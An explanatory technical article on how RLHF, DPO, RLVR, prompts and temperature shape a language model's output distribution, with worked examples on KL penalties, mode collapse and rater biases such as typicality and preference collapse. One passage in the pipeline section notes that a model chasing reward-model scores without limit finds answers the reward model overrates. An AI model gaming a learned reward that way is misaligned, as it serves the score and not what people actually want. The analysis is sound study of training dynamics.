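# How RLHF, prompts and temperature constrain a language model's outputs, and how the constraints hold under changed conditions

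## Language models as probability distributions, and three ways to adjust them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train the model to predict text, most of it from the web, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give answers that people tend to prefer. After training, developers can also adjust the outputs through the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and through sampling settings such as temperature, which control how words are picked from the model's probabilities. Developers use all three methods to make harmful or useless outputs rare.

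### From tokens to texts

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's early Llama models had 32,000 of them, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, note. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Sampling means drawing one token at random in line with them. The program appends that token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

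P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xₙ is the last token and the vertical bar means "given". If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after a question about France, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.3. An answer of several hundred tokens multiplies several hundred such probabilities, so any particular long answer is very improbable. The total probability of a kind of answer, such as all the polite refusals or all the insults, is what matters in practice.

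A base model is trained only to predict text. Its training raises the probability of each token that actually came next in the corpus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage and all the later ones in one notation, in which every token of the corpus carries the same weight, whatever its quality. The training also penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the corpus, so the objective favours covering the full range of the text, including unwelcome material. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists insults and threats, private details of real people, and false claims among the things that models pick up from internet text.

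One prompt can thus lead to very different continuations. Suppose someone types "My neighbour plays loud music at night. What should I do?" On the web, this line might open a sensible advice column, a page of similar questions, or a thread in which somebody recommends smashing the windows. A base model gives some probability to all three, because it is trained to predict the text that usually follows, whether or not that text would help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a mundane example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant with post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

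### Three places to intervene

A language model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y | x). A developer or user who wants different answers can change the model π, the prompt x, or how a program samples y.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes a model into an assistant. It changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine the model's probabilities. The new weights apply in every later conversation, whatever the user types.

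A prompt changes the text a model conditions on without changing its weights. Besides the user's question, it often includes a system prompt, which is text that an application's operator places before the conversation. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, which makes pirate talk likely only while the instruction remains in the context.

Temperature rescales the next-token probabilities just before the model samples a token, without changing the weights or the prompt. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and the rescaling doesn't depend on whether a token is harmful.

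The three controls depend on one another. A prompt works as an instruction largely because post-training has taught the model to treat it as one. A base model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training fixes this partly by teaching the model a format. Developers wrap each turn in markers that label it as the system's, the user's or the assistant's, and the model learns what kind of text belongs in each. Training also changes the effect of temperature, because raising the temperature has less effect when training has already put most of the probability on a few tokens. A claim about how varied a model's answers are is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the temperature.

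### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe what an intervention does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution P is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

The sum runs over all outcomes x. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution P has moved from another distribution Q:

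KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Take a prompt with just two possible answers, A and B.

| Before (A, B) | After (A, B) | Entropy before | Entropy after | KL(after ‖ before) |
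|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.76 |

In the first row, the model's outputs become less varied, and the KL divergence is small. In the second, the model's most likely answer changes, which produces a much larger KL divergence with no loss of variety. A large KL divergence therefore does not prove that a model's outputs have become less diverse. The value also depends on the order in which the distributions are compared, so exchanging "before" and "after" in the first row gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

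For real answers, nobody can sum over every possible text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the practical substitute, in which the program samples an answer, compares the two models' log-probabilities at each token, and adds up the differences.

### The standard pipeline

Lambert traces the classic three-step recipe for post-training to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. In a small experiment that illustrates the steps, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2024).

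The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a base model to imitate example answers to a set of prompts. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. Kirk and colleagues used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries.

The second step produces a reward model. Its training data are prompts with two answers each and a label saying which answer a person preferred. The answers typically come from the SFT model, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) explains. The output is a model that gives any answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), fitted so that

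P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, that 73 per cent will prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap is 1, and that 88 per cent will when the gap is 2. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Kirk and colleagues fitted their model to about 64,000 comparisons.

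Reinforcement learning (RL) is the third step, and it needs the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts without answers. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. But the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a model that chases its scores without limit will find answers that it overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge for leaving it:

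maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05, which subtracts half a point of reward for a move of 10 nats. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point difference in reward corresponds to a 62 per cent preference, so even a modest predicted gain can offset the penalty for a considerable move. This step produces the finished assistant.

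Training recipes have since become larger and more complex. By Lambert's figures, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL, while Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million examples and a million preference pairs. Several recent pipelines, including those of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. This makes it harder to trace a released model's behaviour to a single stage, so small experiments on one stage at a time remain useful.

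### DPO and RLVR

PPO is expensive. Wang and colleagues count four models that must sit in memory at once: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a fourth that estimates future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. It takes the preference pairs and minimises

−ln σ( β ln [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β ln [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

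averaged over all pairs, where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. Each logarithm records how much likelier training has made an answer than it was under the reference model, and the loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, but it learns from a fixed set of answers. It also rewards only the gap. Lambert points out that in practice both answers can lose probability, the rejected one faster, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. How much harm this does is not well known.

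Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RL step of RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the final number is correct, or the code passes its tests, the reward is 1; otherwise it is usually 0. This method produced the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

It is tempting to treat RLHF and RLVR as one thing, since the algorithms overlap. Results for one do not automatically hold for the other, for several reasons:

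- An RLHF reward carries the tastes and mistakes of raters. A check on a sum does not, though it covers only tasks that somebody can check.
- Many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty. Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained without it. Any result that depends on β, or on staying near a reference model, then has nothing to stand on.
- RLVR passes over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, and developers often select problems that the starting model already solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. RLHF runs look quite different.

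Evidence that RLHF makes summaries less varied is therefore not evidence about how RLVR affects the variety of proofs. Many current models have been trained with both.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to the base model. The paper on LIMA, a 2023 model that learned to chat from a small set of examples, proposed that nearly all knowledge and ability come from pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches a model which formats to use. Lambert thinks this was wrong as a general account, because RL on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. He accepts that light post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. The compute figures partly support both views. RL for DeepSeek R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, but that share has been rising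 across the field.

### What "out-of-distribution" means

An input is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training inputs. New wording alone doesn't make it so, because the exact words of nearly every prompt never occurred in training. In their summarisation experiment, Kirk and colleagues counted unseen Reddit posts as in-distribution, because the training posts came from the same source, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as out-of-distribution. The articles differed from the training posts in topic and style, but the task was the same.

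A change of language is another case. Suppose a model's example answers and preference pairs are all in English, and a user writes in Swahili. The pretraining corpus may well have contained Swahili, but the post-training data did not. Because a prompt can lie inside the distribution of one training stage and outside that of the next, calling it "out of distribution" requires saying which stage is meant. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on limited feedback can also assign inaccurate scores to inputs unlike its training data, and that RL will then optimise for those scores.

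When a model moves from chat to using tools, the content of its inputs changes, and those inputs also start to depend on its earlier actions. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. But if an agent, meaning a model that runs commands or browses the web over many steps, deletes a file, the next directory listing lacks that file. If it opens a web page, a stranger's text enters its context. Its actions can lead to situations that no rater ever judged. Developers now train on agent tasks directly, so tool use is no longer new for leading models, but an unfamiliar tool, or a task much longer than any in training, still can be.

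## What the RLHF objective asks the distribution to become

For any given reward and KL coefficient β, a single distribution over answers maximises the RLHF objective, and it has a short formula. Perfect training would produce this target distribution, so we can use it to distinguish the effects of the objective from those of imperfect training.

### Reward without a penalty

Suppose first that there is no penalty. For a fixed prompt, training then maximises the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), over all answers y. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, and it equals the highest reward only when every answer with positive probability has that reward. The optimal model therefore gives only answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie, it may split its probability among them in any way.

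A language model trained only to maximise reward learns to produce just the text that scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would happen even if the model tried every possible text during training and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If one joke is the best, the model tells that joke to everybody who asks for one. Korbak and colleagues list experiments from 2017 to 2021, on tasks such as translation, story generation and code, in which training on reward alone made texts less fluent and less varied.

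They also give two reasons for a model to keep a range of outputs, even when someone who needs a translation or a summary may want only the best one. The spread of a model's probabilities indicates how uncertain it is, which matters in high-stakes uses. A model's most probable output is also often poor, and methods that draw several outputs and compare them do better.

### Deriving the target

With the penalty included, and with the prompt left out of the notation because it stays fixed, the objective is

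J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The lower part of the fraction, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its own sum Z makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

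Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z

The term β ln Z does not depend on π, so training can change only the KL term. That term is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so J is highest there. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the model towards π*.

Rewards enter this formula only through r(y)/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies exp(r(y)/β) and Z by the same factor. DPO has the same target distribution. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels the β ln Z terms and leaves the difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss.

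*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in a way that helps to explain its connection with diversity:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The first term is the model's entropy, so the penalty includes a bonus for spreading probability out. The second term favours texts to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the model from spreading its probability over gibberish.

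### Four jokes

Suppose a user asks for a joke and the reference model tells one of four, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The fourth joke is offensive. The reward model scores the four jokes 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and −2.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 (offensive) | Entropy (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
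| Target, β = 1 | 0.491 | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.006 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.087 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Target, β = 0.02 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For the first joke at β = 1, the product is 0.40 × e¹ = 1.087. The other three products are 0.668, 0.445 and 0.014, so Z is 2.214 and the first joke's new probability is 1.087 / 2.214 = 0.491.

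As β falls, the offensive joke almost disappears well before the model's answers lose their diversity. At β = 1 the offensive joke has fallen from one answer in ten to about one in 160, and the other three jokes have kept most of their variety. The entropy is 1.06 nats, the same as if the offensive joke had been deleted and the rest left in proportion, so nearly all the diversity lost up to this point was the offensive joke. Lowering β to 0.1 then halves the entropy, although only 0.6 per cent of the answers were still offensive, and raises the average reward by just 0.09. At β = 0.02 the model tells only one joke.

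This happens because the offensive joke scores 3 points below the best one, which is a large gap compared with a β of 1. The two other acceptable jokes score only 0.2 below the best one, which is small compared with β.

The example also shows how the penalty prevents complete collapse. A model that always told the first joke would get a reward of 1, but it would be 0.92 nats from the reference model. At β = 1 its total would be 0.08, which is lower than the 0.60 of an unchanged model. The target has a reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.09, for a total of 0.79.

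### Training as Bayesian updating

The target distribution has the form given by Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the assumption that the answer is good as the evidence.

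A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so this reading requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting 1 from every joke's score leaves the target unchanged and gives rewards of 0, −0.2, −0.2 and −3. At β = 1, the likelihoods are then 1, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.05. If the reference model generates jokes and an editor accepts each one with probability equal to its likelihood, the editor will accept about 81 per cent of them. The accepted jokes will appear in the target proportions of 0.491, 0.302, 0.201 and 0.006.

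Lowering β strengthens the evidence, which turns a mild preference into a strong one. Since exp(r/0.1) is the tenth power of exp(r), a β of 0.1 corresponds to ten such editors who judge independently and must all agree. The second and third jokes each get past one editor 82 per cent of the time and past all ten 14 per cent of the time.

The editor's method can also be carried out in practice through rejection sampling, which draws answers, discards some according to their scores, and keeps the rest, without changing the model's weights. RL instead adjusts the weights until the model produces roughly the right proportions by itself, which statisticians call variational inference. On this view, a developer decides both what the target should be and how to approximate it, and can get either decision wrong without the other. To set a target that bans swear words, for example, a developer could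 assign a likelihood of 0 to texts that contain them and 1 to all others. The clean texts would then keep their old probabilities relative to one another.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They point out that RL without a KL penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without RL do well. They also claim that the penalty explains how RLHF keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. But they concede that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on settings such as β, which determines whether the model in the four-joke example tells three jokes or one.

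### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

Three years later, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, started from the same formula and reached a much less favourable verdict. They compare two answers, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

ln [π*(a) / π*(b)] = ln [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

A reward gap between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e raised to the gap divided by β. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, a perfectly trained model would in practice never give the lower-scoring one.

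Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first joke's lead of 0.2 means that 55 per cent of raters prefer it to the second. At β = 1, this lead multiplies the first joke's odds against the second by 1.2, which equals the raters' odds of preferring it. The factor rises to 7.4 at β = 0.1, to 55 at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for their summaries, and to about 22,000 at 0.02. A nearly even split among raters can therefore lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. The formula amplifies a gap in the same way whether it reflects a real preference or an error in the reward.

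*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this, but its proof only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. The paper correctly shows that if the reference model gives every option a positive probability, so does the target. That probability can still be far too small to make outputs diverse. At β = 0.02, the target gives the second joke a probability of about three in 100,000.

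Outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio at every β. The second and third jokes both score 0.8, so the last term of the ratio formula is zero and their ratio stays at three to two. Correct answers in RLVR typically receive equal rewards too. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by a common method 30 per cent of the time, by an equally correct but unusual method 0.3 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. A target with a very small β removes the failures and gives the two methods 99 per cent and 1 per cent. The unusual method is now three times as frequent, but a sample of ten answers will still miss it about nine times in ten. Lowering β further would not help, because nothing in the objective favours the rarer method.

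When a rarer answer scores higher than a common one, β determines which is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small simulation with one answer that scored 0.75 and another that scored 1.0 but was about a seventh as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132, and that the common answer is more likely above that value and the higher-scoring one below it. In the simulation, the more likely answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Raising β to preserve variety therefore also favors common answers over better but rarer ones.

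### Reversing the divergence

The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two distributions. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. When a model with a single peak is fitted to a distribution with two, minimising reverse KL tends to place the model on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. Some researchers have therefore proposed a forward penalty to keep answers diverse.

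GX-Chen and colleagues show that the textbook description does not carry over. With a forward penalty, the target becomes

π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the four jokes at β = 0.1 this gives about 0.797, 0.120, 0.080 and 0.003. The distribution is somewhat more varied than under the usual penalty, but the offensive joke still appears about once in 300 answers, where before it had practically vanished. At β = 0.02 the first joke has 95 per cent. The second and third jokes keep their ratio of three to two here as well, so rare good answers gain no ground on common ones. Forward KL softens the concentration and also lets more harm through.

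Mass covering is a property of minimising the forward KL divergence from a target. Maximising expected reward with a forward KL penalty is a different procedure, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that its gradient is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target.

### What decides between the two accounts

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving diversity, while GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues hold that the usual objective specifies mode collapse. In the conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen's group say that under common settings this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Both groups use the same target distribution, so they do not disagree about the mathematics.

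Korbak and colleagues compare training with a penalty to training without one, and by that comparison any positive β keeps some variety. GX-Chen and colleagues instead ask whether every high-reward answer ends up with a high probability. The reference model itself may fail this test, since it can give a good answer a low probability before RL begins.

The rest of the disagreement depends on β and the reward gaps. The objective removes a harmful answer when β is much smaller than the gap between harmful and acceptable answers, and it preserves variety when β is larger than the gaps among the acceptable ones. For the four jokes, a β of 1 meets both conditions and a β of 0.02 meets only the first. If the three acceptable jokes had all scored 1.0, even a β of 0.02 would have given them probabilities of 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. A low β therefore reduces variety most when rewards are finely graded,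 as a reward model's scores are. With a pass-or-fail check, the target keeps most of its variety even at a low β, unless the reference model already strongly favours one correct answer.

The four-joke example may also exaggerate the problem, because with real texts very many answers can score close to the maximum. If 10,000 jokes scored within 0.01 of the best, then at β = 0.1 none of them would lose more than a tenth of its probability relative to the best one, and the target would remain very diverse. The number of answers that keep substantial probability depends on how much the reward differs between good ones. This varies from prompt to prompt, but developers normally set one β for all of them.

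β can also change during a run. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that adjusted β to reach a chosen KL divergence. The controller raised β by up to 2 per cent per update when the divergence was too high, and lowered β by up to the same amount when the divergence was too low. As β changes, the target distribution shifts during training.

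These calculations suggest that raising β should restore variety, but it did not in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, so the target distribution cannot fully explain the loss of variety.

### Why trained models can be narrower than the target

GX-Chen and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both answers. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model had favoured. But when rewards are equal, the target distribution keeps the starting model's ratio between the two answers. Unless that ratio was already extreme, these runs became narrower than the target, and any run that settled on 2 ended up favouring the answer that the target makes less likely. With a modified reward that the researchers designed,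 many runs kept both answers, which suggests that the model could produce both.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to how training approaches the target, not to the target itself. They prove that with a pass-or-fail reward, as β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their old proportions. RL minimises the reverse divergence to this target, KL(π ‖ π*), which in their view reduces diversity because it penalises the model only slightly for ignoring one of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the target whichever direction of the divergence is minimised, so the mode-seeking tendency should disappear. That is true when the model fits the target perfectly, but real training doesn't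 achieve a perfect fit.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested their explanation on formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters, kept the filtered target fixed, and varied only the divergence that training minimised. Models trained with divergences close to forward KL solved more theorems at least once in 256 attempts, while those trained with divergences close to reverse KL were more likely to succeed on the first attempt, so the choice of divergence must matter in practice. They did not test finely graded rewards, for which the target itself can be narrow.

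Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the maximisation of average reward, which RL researchers call expected return. They analyse a simplified learner that picks one of several outcomes and follows the exact gradient. The advantage a of an outcome is its reward minus the learner's current average reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they derive

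d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where t is training time. Each advantage appears multiplied by the outcome's own probability, because a learner gets more feedback on what it does more often.

In the joke example, the average reward starts at 0.60, so the second and third jokes both have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each advantage by the joke's probability gives 0.06 and 0.04. The logarithm of the ratio of the second joke's probability to the third's therefore starts growing at a rate of 0.02, although raters like the two jokes equally well. Both jokes lose probability to the first, but the third loses it faster and keeps falling further behind the second as long as the average reward is below their shared score of 0.8.

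To demonstrate the effect, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints. The learner could reach the first by 35 paths and the second by 7. They trained it with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that compares each attempt with others from the same batch, and added an entropy bonus. The learner found both endpoints early on, but by the end it went to the first almost every time. A learner that took all 42 paths equally often would reach the first endpoint 83 per cent of the time, so the layout explains part of the imbalance but not the near-total loss of the second endpoint.

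Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. Their argument is strong for training without a KL penalty but weaker for RLHF. With a positive β and exact gradients, their simplified learner would settle at the target derived above, where equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. They acknowledge that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse, but they think it needs careful tuning. The pressure also fades as training succeeds, because all the advantages are close to zero once nearly every answer earns the same reward. A model whose training ends early may therefore keep much of its variety. In RLVR without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same average reward, so the course of training determines which mixture remains.

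The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, made a related argument earlier. In their example, a model receives a reward of 1 for the word "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Whenever it outputs "party", its estimate of the average reward drops, so the next "wedding" looks better than expected and gains more probability. This can go on without limit, even though the two rewards never change. Commenters attributed the effect to a learning rate that never falls and to insufficient exploration. Turner later added that evidence had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed, though he stood by the theoretical analysis under its assumptions.

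The penalty that a training program applies may even differ from the one in the formula. Programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still yield a wrong gradient. If a programmer subtracts the simplest estimate, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, from the reward, the gradient is correct on average. If the programmer adds it directly to the loss instead, its average gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. Training then behaves on average as if there were no penalty, whatever the value of β. When Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems, several runs became unstable. The version that GRPO popularized puts a different estimator in the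 loss. It trained stably in their tests, but its gradient is also biased. Computing a model's target from a published β therefore also requires knowing how its developers coded the penalty.

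## How raters' preferences enter the distribution: typical wording, length, flattery and overconfidence

In RLHF, the reward that shapes the target distribution is learned from people's comparisons of answers. If a feature other than quality sways those comparisons, the reward model learns to score it highly, and RL then makes answers with that feature more common. Researchers have studied several such features, including familiar wording, length and agreement with the user. Training also amplifies small majorities in raters' preferences and the reward model's mistakes.

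### Typical wording

In the four-joke example, the second and third jokes had equal scores, so the target kept their original ratio of three to two. Such a tie is possible only if raters don't care which of two equally good jokes is more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also introduces a prompting method of that name, argue that raters do care. Psychologists have found that people come to like what they see often, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues expect the same of the people who label preference data. They call this tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

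r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The second term is α times the log-probability that a base model gives the answer, which measures how typical the answer is. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to it.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model, and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness,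 the estimates fell only to 0.46 and 0.49. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, although one of those datasets has labels from GPT-4 instead of people.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in usefulness. If typical prose is also clearer or better organised, α includes some real quality as well as bias. The regression also has no term for length.

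Substituting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives, for a fixed prompt,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( [r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)] / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The typicality term can be moved out of the exponential, because exp((α/β) ln π_ref(y)) is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the target is thus the reference distribution raised to the power γ and rescaled. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability towards answers that were already common, and a lower β makes the shift larger. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this shift, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully.

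With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Suppose the three harmless jokes are equally useful. The reference model produces them in the proportions 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, and the target proportions are 0.87, 0.13 and 0.01.

These figures are only illustrative, because the units don't match. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For 100-token answers, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so γ at β = 0.1 would be only about 1.06. Even this can matter for long texts. If one answer is half a nat per token more typical than another, their totals differ by 50 nats, and the extra exponent of 0.057 multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical answer by about 17. The HelpSteer test is good evidence that α is positive, but it does not measure how much diversity a real training run loses as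 a result.

### From a slight majority to near-total dominance

Raters also disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two projects in which people who judged the same pairs of outputs disagreed 23 and 37 per cent of the time. In the paper's opening example, 51 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model captures this exactly. Training on reward alone then produces a model that always gives A, though one might want its answers to reflect the split.

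With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on β and on the reference model. Since the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, the earlier ratio formula becomes

odds of A after training = (odds of A under the reference model) × (raters' odds of preferring A)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the share of A among the trained model's answers is as follows.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
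|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.05, a 60 per cent majority already silences the minority almost completely.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this near-disappearance of minority preferences, but they trace it mainly to the reference model. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer a tea recommendation to a coffee one, and that the reference model recommends coffee 99 times in 100. At β = 1, the trained model will recommend tea only 1.5 per cent of the time, so a model's answers can collapse onto the option that most raters like less.

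Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by sampling two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta. In most pairs, the reference model gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since longer answers are less probable. If so, the test reveals little about opinions, because a model can express the same opinion in many ways. An earlier study that they cite provides more direct evidence. It found that language models often put over 99 per cent of their probability on the dominant opinion in a population, though it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

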